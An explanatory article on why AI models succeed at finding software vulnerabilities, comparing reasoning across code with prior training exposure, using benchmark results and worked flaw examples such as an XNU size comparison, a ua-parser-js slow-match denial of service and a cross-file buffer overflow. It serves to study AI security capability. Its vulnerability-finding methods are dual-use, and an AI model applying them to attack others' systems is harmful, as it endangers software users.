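# Why language models succeed at finding software vulnerabilities: reasoning across code and prior exposure

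## How does a language model look for software vulnerabilities?

A software vulnerability is a defect in a program that lets someone break a security rule the program should enforce. For example, it may let one user read another user's files, or let a stranger on the network run commands on the machine. Large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now find serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. One explanation is that they can work out how distant parts of a program affect each other. A competing explanation is that training has already taught them a great deal about the vulnerabilities, projects and programming languages they encounter.

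Much of the difficulty in finding a flaw comes from program state, meaning the values, memory contents and permissions at a given point in a program's run. For example, a line that copies ten items into a block of memory looks the same whether the block has room for ten at that moment, which is safe, or only eight, which is dangerous.

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe a flaw of this sort inside a single function in XNU, the core of the operating systems on Apple's computers and phones. The function receives a batch of network messages and copies them back to the program that asked for them. To save work, it tries to reuse an existing structure that lists where the data should go. The programmer wrote in a comment that the structure should be reused if it is large enough, but the comparison below the comment is the wrong way round.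 The function therefore also reuses the structure when it is too small, and the system then writes past the end of it. Finding the flaw required connecting the intention in the comment with the direction of the comparison a few lines away, yet the mistake shipped in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues, who found it with a language model, call it trivial to identify for someone who is looking at the right code and knows what to look for, but those conditions are hard to meet in an operating system.

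A disclosed flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for that one defect. Bajaj and colleagues report 48,244 CVEs for 2025. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of bug classes, which are recurring kinds of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using memory after the program has freed it. CVE records and CWE entries are public text, so both can end up in models' training data.

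### Three tasks with one name

Researchers and companies use "finding vulnerabilities" for at least three different tasks.

The oldest task is judging a single function. A researcher gives the model a fragment of code, and the model classifies it as vulnerable or not, sometimes adding the CWE class. Machine learning entered the field this way nearly a decade ago, when researchers trained small neural networks on code fragments or on graphs of a program's structure. PrimeVul, a collection with about 7,000 vulnerable functions, tests this ability. A good score shows that the model can classify fragments someone else has chosen, but the test doesn't measure searching. The fragment may also lack the information needed to judge it, since whether a memory copy is safe often depends on a length check in another function that the model isn't shown.

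In reproduction, the model receives the project's code and a written description of a known flaw, and has to build an input that triggers the flaw, called a proof of concept. Success shows that the model could locate the code behind the description and work out which conditions make the program reach it. It doesn't show whether the model would have suspected that code without the description.

An unaided search of a repository (the full set of a project's files) starts with no description of a flaw and no chosen fragment of code. Across the 920 real cases in *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the median project has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines of code, and the median repair touches seven lines in one file. The model has to decide where to look and when to drop a wrong suspicion. False alarms also matter here, because a person has to read every report. In May 2025 the researcher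 Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, with no tools around it, to find a flaw in the Linux kernel. The ratio of signal to noise was roughly 1 to 50, according to *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models.

So a model that labels code fragments well may still fail to find a vulnerability in a project of 1,800 files. A model that searches well may also do badly on isolated fragments, because it can't look up the context it needs.

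### One run, step by step

Researchers now mostly use agents for reproduction and unaided search. An agent is a model that can search files, run programs and decide its own next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the files, tools, instructions and checks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that programmers use for ordinary coding work.

A score depends on both the model and the harness. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 615 search tasks in two harnesses. It crashed the target program in 18.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands tended to load whole files, which filled up the limited space the model has for text.

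*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces a run of Codex on ua-parser-js, a JavaScript library that identifies a visitor's browser and device from the headers of a web request. The library has about 46.5 million downloads a week. In each turn of the run, the model acts and gets a result back.

By turn 7, Codex has searched the source code and picked out three places: where the library reads the device name from a Client Hints header, where a call passes a string built from that name to a helper function, and where the helper compares the string with a text pattern. In turn 9, it raises the possibility that the header, which comes from outside, flows into the helper with no limit on its length. This matters because this kind of pattern can take far longer to match as the text grows.

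Codex then reads the related code. In turn 13 it finds that the library limits the length of the User-Agent header but not of Client Hints. In turn 16 it runs a trial input to test its suspicion and confirms that the match is slow. In turn 18 it reports a flaw that would let an outsider tie up the server with excessive work.

No single line here is plainly wrong, unlike the comparison in XNU. The finder had to combine where the value came from, how much computation the match takes, and the lack of a limit that exists for a neighbouring header. This is a cross-function flaw, one that a reader can see only by combining facts from two or more functions. Neither a person nor a model could tell from the helper function alone whether its input has a maximum length.

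Bajaj and colleagues divide the same kind of work into five phases. The agent maps the target, decides which components and bug classes deserve attention, proposes candidate flaws, verifies each one, and passes on the verified flaws for reporting or repair. Verification can mean running the program or asking a second agent to check. In the XNU search, the agent was not entirely unaided, because the researchers prompted it with combinations of a module and a bug class. They then tested the candidates on a version of XNU with built-in checks for memory errors. A reliable way to check whether a suspected flaw is real is called an oracle. With a good oracle, a model can make many wrong guesses and still find real flaws, because the wrong guesses are filtered out.

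The record of a run doesn't show what made the model suspect a flaw. In the ua-parser-js run, the model may have followed the header's value through the code, or it may have read about many slow patterns in other libraries and known to check for a missing limit.

### CyberGym and its scores

The pace of change is clearest on CyberGym, a reproduction benchmark that a group at the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2025. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have used it to evaluate their models.

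*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes such projects by feeding them large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. For each flaw, the agent gets the code from before the repair, a working copy of the program, and a short description. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the description by rephrasing the developers' note on the repair. The agent submits an input, sees the result, and can try again.

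An input counts as a success only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. If both crash, the agent has triggered a bug other than the target. Sanitizers, checks that a compiler builds into the program, turn a memory error into a crash with an error report, so no human has to judge the result.

That is Level 1, the standard task. Level 0 leaves out the description, Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 also adds the repair.

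At first the best systems solved about a fifth of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% in the OpenHands harness, and GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues turned on its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Models trained specifically for software engineering solved at most 2.0%, so practice at ordinary bug fixing did not transfer to these tasks.

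In April 2026, ten months after the release, Anthropic's Mythos model scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Tian and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 84.5% inside Claude Code. More recently, several companies have reported scores above 90%. An earlier jump occurred in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic systems run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Irregular, the finalists found 86% of the planted flaws in the last round, compared with 37% a year before.

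Small differences between the top CyberGym scores probably mean little. The company depthfirst examined failed tasks and traced some failures to harness restrictions, mismatched crash records, or descriptions that disagreed with the repair. It concludes that a rise from 90% to 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst has its own evaluation to promote, but Wang and colleagues, who created CyberGym, report a result that gives this conclusion some support. When they checked 300 tasks by hand, their filter for informative descriptions had a precision of 96%, which suggests that a few percent of the tasks may lack information the agent needs.

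The description is a bigger limitation, because it means that CyberGym at Level 1 tests discovery only in part. One description identifies the faulty module, the missing check on the length of uncompressed data, and the memory overrun that can result. Codex had to work out roughly this kind of information for itself between turns 7 and 13 of the ua-parser-js run. Reproducing the flaw is still hard, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

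*CyberGym-E2E*, from an overlapping Berkeley group, omits the description. The agent gets the code and the means to build it, and has to find a flaw, crash the program with it, and write a repair that keeps the project's own tests passing. In a separate repair-only setting, the agent receives the crashing input and the crash record, and only has to write the repair. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row below, where Shi and colleagues removed the cost limit.

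| Model | Repair only | Crashed the program | Crash plus valid repair | Repair also fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models differ much more in how often they find a flaw than in how well they repair one. The last column counts the runs in which the agent's repair also stopped the crash that OSS-Fuzz had originally recorded, and it is much lower than the column before it. A large project can contain many flaws, and most of the gap comes from runs in which the agent found a different flaw and made a valid repair, which Shi and colleagues count as a success. For a maintainer who wants fewer flaws, 65.9% is the relevant figure for GPT-5.4. The 22.2% figure is a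 closer measure of whether the model will find one particular flaw that nobody has pointed out, although it may be too low, because the agents were not told to keep looking after their first find.

In the typical successful run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent starts by taking function names and file paths from a vulnerability description. The end-to-end setting should not include such a description, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

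Newer models do well on other tests that include finding vulnerabilities. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests models on finding and patching security bugs. On November 5, 2026, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%.

Both Berkeley benchmarks cover memory errors in C and C++ programs because sanitizers catch those errors reliably. The slow match in ua-parser-js corrupts no memory, so sanitizers would not detect it. The age of CyberGym's flaws also complicates its results. They were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025, so a model with more recent training data may have been trained on a flaw or its fix.

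## What do the two explanations claim, and what would tell them apart?

If a model's training data included the fix for a CyberGym vulnerability, the model may solve that task without following the code at all. Most cases are less clear-cut. The training data may not include a particular Linux kernel vulnerability, but may still include most of the kernel's code, many articles about earlier kernel vulnerabilities, and a vast amount of other C code.

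The reasoning explanation is that models find flaws by working out how state set in one part of a program affects another part. It implies that a model can find a flaw whenever the code it is given contains all the necessary facts, even if the software is unlike anything in its training data. The exposure explanation is that success depends on what was in the training data. It implies that the detection rate, the share of real flaws that a model finds, will fall as software becomes less like that data, even if the flaws are no harder to trace.

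Both explanations could be partly right, so a test has to vary either how familiar the software is or how hard the code is to trace, hold the other constant, and measure how much the detection rate changes.

### Five grades of prior exposure

Prior exposure can mean anything from having read the answer to knowing the programming language. It divides into five grades, and the slow text match in ua-parser-js shows how they differ.

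A model that had read a report of this exact flaw could name it, which is recall. Lesser kinds of prior exposure count as familiarity. A model that knew the codebase might remember that the library limits the length of the User-Agent header, and so notice that Client Hints has no such limit. A model that knew the platform, in this case the web, would know that visitors control what those headers contain. One that knew the language would know how slowly JavaScript can match certain text patterns, and one that knew the bug class would have read about other libraries in which a long input makes pattern matching slow.

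Researchers can test for these grades in three main ways. They can use flaws that became public after the training cutoff, the date the model's training data ends. They can rename a program's functions and variables, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. Or they can choose a platform that few people write about. The table shows what to expect from a model that relied on only one grade.

| What the model met in training | Flaws newer than the cutoff | Known flaws in renamed code | Rare platforms |
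|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw itself | Failure | Large drop | Success only on flaws that someone has already published |
| The codebase | Success in projects it knows, failure in others | Drop, if names were the link to what it knows | Failure on most projects, since few are well known |
| The platform | Success, even in new projects | Small drop, if the platform's own function names stay | Large drop |
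| The language | Success | Little or no drop | Drop only if the language is rare too |
| The bug class | Success, unless the kind of flaw is new | Little or no drop | Small drop, if the same kinds of flaw occur there |

Each test rules out some grades of prior exposure but not others. If a model finds a flaw that nobody had reported, it didn't recall that flaw, but it may know the project very well. If it still succeeds after the renaming, it didn't depend on the names, but it may have recognised the structure of the code. Almost none of these tests could rule out reasoning or knowledge of languages and bug classes.

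Prior exposure to bug classes is the hardest kind to rule out. According to *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an article from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, most security issues discovered each year are variants of known patterns, and wholly new classes are uncommon. So a model that only matched code against known bug classes would still have plenty to find.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) proposes that a model that understands the root causes of vulnerabilities should perform consistently when researchers change the mix of training examples, switch to another dataset, or rewrite the code without changing its meaning. If it doesn't, it may be responding to surface cues such as the length of a function, which would be a third explanation. Even a model that performs consistently could be relying on broad knowledge of bug classes.

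### What distance should do to the detection rate

Testing models on flaws that require connecting distant pieces of code distinguishes reasoning from knowledge of bug classes better than testing them on new flaws or renamed code. The best measure of distance is how many separate facts the finder has to connect and how many functions lie between them, not how many lines of code. Finding the XNU flaw required connecting two facts a few lines apart, while finding the ua-parser-js flaw required connecting three facts from different places in the library.

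If a model remembers a flaw, its success rate should hardly fall as the relevant pieces of code get further apart, because it doesn't need to trace the connections between them. If it only matches known patterns, it should do well while the whole pattern fits inside one function, then do abruptly worse once a deciding fact lies elsewhere. If it reasons across the code, its success rate should decline gradually, because each additional connection is another chance to make a mistake.

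Suppose a model gets each link right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete a chain of 2 links 90% of the time, 10 links 60% of the time, and 20 links 36% of the time. If the model improved to 99% per link, its success on 20 links would rise to 82%. A modest general improvement in reasoning could therefore make a model suddenly much better at finding complicated flaws.

Real curves will be messier, partly because an agent can run the program to check a link, which stops some mistakes from spreading. A model may also miss a distant fact because it never opened the second file, which is a failure of search rather than reasoning. A researcher can distinguish the two by giving the model all the relevant functions and checking whether it connects them.

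### What security researchers have argued

Thomas Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, argues that models use stored knowledge to spot possible bugs and reasoning to check them. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, argues that a model's weights already encode how the parts of large codebases fit together before it reads the target code, such as whether KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, is connected to the kernel's timers. In his account, the weights also hold the full library of documented bug classes. The model matches those classes against the code, then works out whether outside input can reach the suspicious line and under what conditions, a step Ptacek calls constraint-solving.

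Ptacek also describes an old flaw in Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Rails accepted request parameters in a format called YAML, the YAML code could create any kind of object, and creating an object ran further code. Together these facts let outsiders run code on the server. Ptacek thinks a model trained on the world's open-source web frameworks already understands all of this and only needs to be asked.

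I can't see that the example favours one explanation.

 Connecting three components takes reasoning, but each fact concerns a popular platform, and the combination itself has been public for more than a decade.

A vulnerability researcher whom Ptacek consulted leaned further towards prior exposure. They expect agents to find working zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in everything, but regard these as variations on well-documented patterns. Many techniques have never been published, and whether models can rediscover them is an open question. A benchmark of undocumented techniques could test this, but publishing it would document the techniques.

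Anthropic puts more weight on general ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model for its security skills, and that these skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They prefer to test it on zero-days, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

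The argument works against recall, which does happen. When the same team asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux kernel flaws, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. But finding a zero-day in a famous project doesn't rule out the other four grades of prior exposure. The general training data could still have included security writing, even without explicit security training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues themselves end by crediting "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" alongside intelligence and thoroughness.

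An earlier Anthropic account also mixes the two explanations. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 reads and reasons about code as a human researcher would, and gave three examples. In OpenSC, a program for smart cards, the model searched for functions that programmers often misuse, which relies mainly on knowledge of bug classes. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it noticed that the code assumed compressed data is always smaller than the original, and it combined general knowledge of the compression algorithm with reasoning about the library to work out when this would be false. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, it found a past security fix in the project's history and looked for other calls to the same function that still lacked the fix. Because the model found that fix during the run, prior exposure to it may have played no part.

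A result on CyberGym supports the reasoning explanation better than these anecdotes do. GPT-5's score nearly tripled with its thinking mode on, while its training data presumably stayed the same. But extra thinking might also help a model retrieve partly memorized material, so the gain may not come entirely from tracing code.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, makes a stronger claim than Anthropic. In a blog post excerpted in LWN's *Firefox*, it says that elite researchers rely largely on reasoning through source code to find the flaws that random testing misses, and that Mythos Preview is just as capable. Mozilla has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't. But Firefox is a famous open-source project, so Mozilla's experience can't show how the model would do on obscure software.

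Schneier and Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that language models perform best on inputs that resemble their training data, such as major browsers, the Linux kernel and popular web frameworks. They think Mythos is probably least able to find flaws without expert help in industrial control systems, medical device firmware and bespoke financial software. Iozzo, a security researcher, also asks whether models succeed only on well-known software, and has tried to answer the question with an experiment on disguised code.

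### Is the contrast a false one?

Models learn to reason from examples, so in a sense every success depends on prior exposure. An experiment could still separate the two explanations, because learning a method from many examples is different from remembering an answer. Several groups have tried to measure this difference.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question they ranked 5 million documents from the training data by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a document were missing from training.

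For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply absent from the sample.

The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method. Documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or mathematics, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers were different. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. The equivalent in security would be learning from thousands of programs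 how to follow a length from the code that sets it to the code that uses it.

The evidence is limited because simple arithmetic is very different from tracing state through a kernel, and the documents were only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues also say they don't rule out contamination (test items or their answers in the training data) or brittle reasoning.

The method is also imperfect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. For facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both things the fact connected. An answer's absence from the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Still, Ruis and colleagues applied the same method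 to both kinds of question, so its general weakness doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

Studies of models' internals separate recall from reasoning less cleanly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights that they had linked to reciting memorised text. The model became worse at recalling facts but could still find facts in a text it was given and reason logically. This suggests that remembering a codebase and reading one may depend on partly different mechanisms. However, the model also became worse at arithmetic, which Ruis and colleagues had counted as reasoning. *Reason to Rote* (2025) also found overlap, as the circuits for memorised answers appeared to contain those for general solutions.

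The clearest test of the two explanations uses a toy problem that resembles program state. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, where each relation leads from one entity to another. They showed a small model every such step on its own, but left some steps out of the longer chains used in training. They then tested it on chains that needed those steps, which it had seen only as single facts. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone, so the model needed both the facts and practice at combining them.

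A new cross-function flaw in a familiar library poses much the same problem. Training may have covered what each function does but not the combination that makes the program unsafe. The two explanations still differ on how similar a training example must be to a flaw before a model can find it. Recall requires the flaw itself to have appeared in training, while reasoning across code requires only general methods and facts that were learned in training or are available for the model to read.

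### A two-by-two test

The simplest design that can separate the explanations varies both familiarity and distance. A researcher collects flaws from a familiar and an unfamiliar platform, choosing from each some flaws whose facts lie close together in the code and some whose facts lie far apart. The detection rates below are invented.

| | Nearby facts | Distant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar platform | 80% | 50% |
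| Unfamiliar platform | 60% | 20% |

The average rate is 25 points higher on the familiar platform than on the unfamiliar one (65% against 40%) because of familiarity, and 35 points lower for distant facts than for nearby ones (35% against 70%) because of distance. A study that compared only nearby facts on the familiar platform (80%) with distant facts on the unfamiliar one (20%) would show a 60-point gap but not how much of it came from each cause.

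Familiarity also helps more when the facts are distant, adding 30 points instead of 20. This may be because a model that already knows what a platform's functions do can skip reading them, which shortens the chain. If familiarity and distance acted independently, the gap between the two platforms would be the same in both columns.

The 35-point drop in detection when the facts are far apart would count against pure recall, but it wouldn't by itself prove that the model reasons. The remaining 20% detection rate on an unfamiliar platform would be stronger evidence of reasoning, because it would be hard to explain by knowledge of the platform, especially if the model could also describe the chain of facts correctly. Knowledge of the language and bug class could still have helped.

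A small study could measure the two average effects but not the difference between 30 and 20 points. With 100 independent flaws in each cell and one attempt per flaw, the standard error would be about 4.5 points for each average effect and 9 points for the 10-point difference, so that difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 630 flaws per cell, or about 2,500 in all, which is more than CyberGym contains.

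### Why popular platforms are hard to compare with obscure ones

Platforms differ in many ways besides how often they appear in training data. Popular ones have better tools, including debuggers and sanitizers. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 and reported proved real, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues attribute to memory errors being easy to check. The same model might look much worse on a platform without such checks, even if its initial guesses were just as good.

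Past audits bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Researchers have searched popular software for decades, so most of the easy flaws are gone. Much obscure software has "never even seen a fuzzer", in a phrase that Ptacek quotes. One reader of Schneier and Lie's essay objected on these grounds, pointing out that industrial and medical software is often badly insecure. If easier flaws raised the detection rate on the unfamiliar platform by 15 percentage points, a true familiarity effect of 25 points would appear to be 10 points.

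The types of flaws also differ. Operating systems and browsers contain many memory errors because much of their code is in C and C++, while a web application is more likely to have a missing permission check. CSET notes that automated techniques struggle with complex business rules and with many changes of state between components, whereas simple pattern matching can find some flaws that are more local. Comparing two platforms may therefore amount to comparing two classes of bugs.

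An agent working on a popular project also has more to read during the run, such as manuals and past security fixes. The GhostScript search shows how useful a project's history can be. A researcher who wants to isolate prior exposure has to remove that material or supply equally good material for the obscure platform.

Distance has a similar problem, because facts that are far apart usually occur in larger programs, where an agent with a fixed budget may run out of time or money before it reaches the second fact. Researchers can reduce these problems by putting the same flaw into matched programs or translating one program into a less common language, so that the necessary facts stay the same. But a planted flaw may look out of place, and a translation may add clues or mistakes.

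## Can models follow program state across distant parts of the code?

A program that receives messages over a network might be split across three files. A function in the first file reads each message's length, rejects messages longer than 256 bytes, and passes on the others. A function in the second file puts an 8-byte header in front of the message and adds 8 to the length. A function in the third file copies the result into a 256-byte buffer, a reserved block of memory.

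A message of 250 bytes passes the check. The header brings it to 258 bytes, so the copy writes 2 bytes past the end of the buffer. No single function contains an obvious mistake. The program has a length limit, the arithmetic is right, and the copy moves exactly as many bytes as its caller specifies.

To detect this flaw, a model has to find three facts: the limit of 256, the added 8, and the buffer's size. It also has to work out that all three functions handle the same length, even if it is called `len` in one file and `total` in another. It has to keep the limit available while it reads the other two files, and then combine the facts. If n is the length of the original message, the check guarantees that n is between 0 and 256, so n + 8 can be as large as 264. The copy overruns the buffer when n + 8 is more than 256, so when n is 249 or more. Only 8 of the 257 permitted lengths cause the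 error, so a programmer could test the program many times without noticing it.

If the third file rejected any total above 256 just before the copy, the program would be safe, even with the same limit, header and buffer. A model that connected only those three facts would raise a false alarm. To rule that out, it has to confirm that no such check exists, which it can do only by reading all the code between the addition and the copy. The same check would be useless if it ran before the program added the header.

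*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in libgit2, a library that programs use to work with the version-control system Git. When one function receives an empty packet, it reports success but returns a null pointer, an address that points to no data. A function in another file checks only for success before using the pointer, which can crash the program. Neither function is clearly wrong by itself, because returning a null pointer can be a deliberate signal and relying on a result after a success report is normally reasonable. The paper cites an estimate that 24.3% of vulnerabilities in real repositories involve more than one function.

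### Why writing things down helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and can use information from earlier tokens when processing later ones. If the model has to answer as soon as it has read the code, a longer program doesn't get more layers. This is a problem when each value depends on the one before it, as when a loop updates a variable a thousand times.

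In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied this limit using finite automata. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of possible states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and the next symbol it reads. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that can be solved by a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, simulating some automata falls outside that class.

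The limit changes if the transformer can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes one state for each input symbol, applying the automaton's rule to the previous state and the current symbol. It has just written the previous state and can look up the symbol in its input, so each step needs only a small calculation that fits in a fixed number of layers.

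The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes out. For an input of length n, about log n steps (roughly 10 for 1,000 symbols) add little, while a number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any automaton. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in n, such as n², a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

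For the three-file program, the model could usefully note "length at most 256" after the first file and "length at most 264" after the second. When it reached the copy, it would only have to compare 264 with 256. File search helps differently, by letting an agent open a file when it needs a fact and reopen it later to check the exact line.

### What the theorems leave open

Finding the three-file flaw takes one addition and one comparison, so this theory doesn't rule out a transformer finding it in a single pass. The impossibility results concern inputs that can grow without limit. The positive results are also limited, because they assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens, and show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't mean training will find those weights.

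Real code also doesn't show every state change. An automaton's input lists every symbol, but a program may branch on a random number or on the reply from an outside service. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a model then can't calculate the next state and has to track a distribution over possible states. The same happens when a model skips a loop to save computation and so can't determine the loop's exact effect.

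Finding a vulnerability requires knowing whether any input can produce a state that breaks a security rule, rather than which state one particular input produces. This can make the work easier, since the range from 8 to 264 covers all 257 permitted message lengths at once. But branches can make it harder, because each may need its own range, and ten successive yes-or-no branches can create 1,024 routes through the code.

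### How well do trained models track variables?

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents StateBench, which tests whether models can work out the final values of several variables after a long series of updates. It has four levels of difficulty:

| Kind of update | Example | Frontier models on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A variable gets a value once and keeps it | x is 4 | Strong |
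| A new constant replaces the old value | x was 4 and is now 2 | Strong |
| The new value depends on the old one | x becomes x + 5 | Chance level |
| Variables take values from each other | x and y swap | Chance level |

The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Their accuracy on the two harder levels fell to chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These results are relevant to the three-file program because adding a header to a message updates its length in the same way as x + 5. But they don't mean that a frontier model would miss the program's flaw, because the program updates the length only once, whereas StateBench goes up to 64,000 updates. Long chains of updates are more likely to matter in code such as a decompressor, where a loop may change a position in memory thousands of times.

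StateBench examined CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions, to find out whether ordinary code resembles the harder levels. It counted the steps at which changing a variable could change the function's final output. Many functions had very few such steps and many others had a lot, which suggests that some ordinary code requires the harder kind of tracking.

The StateBench results may also partly reflect prior exposure. Smaller pretrained models did much better when the updates looked like questions from RULER, an existing test that uses long texts, than when updates with the same logic described changes to spreadsheet cells. The models may have been trained on more text in the first format, although the spreadsheet version may also have been harder to read.

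*Debugging code world models* (2026) studies code world models, which are language models trained to predict how each command in a program changes its variables. The researchers tested one on sequences of 8 to 128 steps that rearranged five values, and its accuracy dropped sharply as the sequences grew. When they supplied the correct command at each step, so that the model only had to predict the resulting state, it could track the state through hundreds of steps. Most failures had come from writing down the wrong command rather than from applying a command wrongly.

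This model wrote out the full state after every step, which turned one long calculation into many short ones, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. The result suggests that losing its place in a program can be a bigger problem for a model than working out what a line does. If that is also true of real code, being able to reopen a file should help an agent, because the agent can copy the next line instead of recalling it.

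### Do callers and callees help?

A function's callers are the functions that call it, and its callees are the functions it calls. If models find cross-function flaws by reasoning across code, showing them callers and callees should help, at least when that code contains the fact that determines whether there is a flaw.

Lira and colleagues tested this with four relatively cheap models on 509 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They gave each model the vulnerable function alone, with its direct callees, or with its direct callers. The prompt asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. One person scored a sample of the explanations for detected vulnerabilities. For full marks, an explanation had to correctly identify the flaw's type, location and cause, and say how to fix or exploit it.

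| Model | Detected: function alone | Detected: with callees | Detected: with callers | Full marks for explanation, function alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 93.6% | $7.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 81.9% | $3.76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 83.5% | 77.4% | 90.3% | $3.04 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 54.0% | 69.2% | 88.8% | $0.87 |

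The added functions roughly doubled the length of the average C prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers. They brought no statistically significant improvement for any model.

The researchers could not extract callers or callees for many functions, so the columns cover different sets of flaws. On functions that appeared in both conditions, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when callees were included, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 87.8% to 77.0% with callers. Both drops were statistically significant, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. The Python results showed no significant differences either, but at most 27 Python functions had callers or callees, and the C++ sample was even smaller.

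Lira and colleagues conclude that the extra code can act as noise, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash can get what they need from a single function. Both conclusions are uncertain because every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's 97.6% may therefore partly reflect a tendency to give that answer. The two GPT models' scores may have dropped because the extra code confused them, or because it made them more cautious about calling code vulnerable, which would have reduced false alarms on safe code.

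The explanation scores are better evidence than the detection rates, since a model can't get full marks by always answering "vulnerable". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly gave the flaw's type, location and cause in 96.8% of the sample when it saw only the function. Most of these flaws must have left strong clues inside the function, unless the model recalled them. Lira and colleagues can't rule out recall, because the flaws come from public CVE records. Their filter selected functions with identifiable callers or callees, but the flaws didn't necessarily depend on those other functions. They scored explanations only when the model saw the function alone, so the study can't show whether adding callers and callees improved the explanations.

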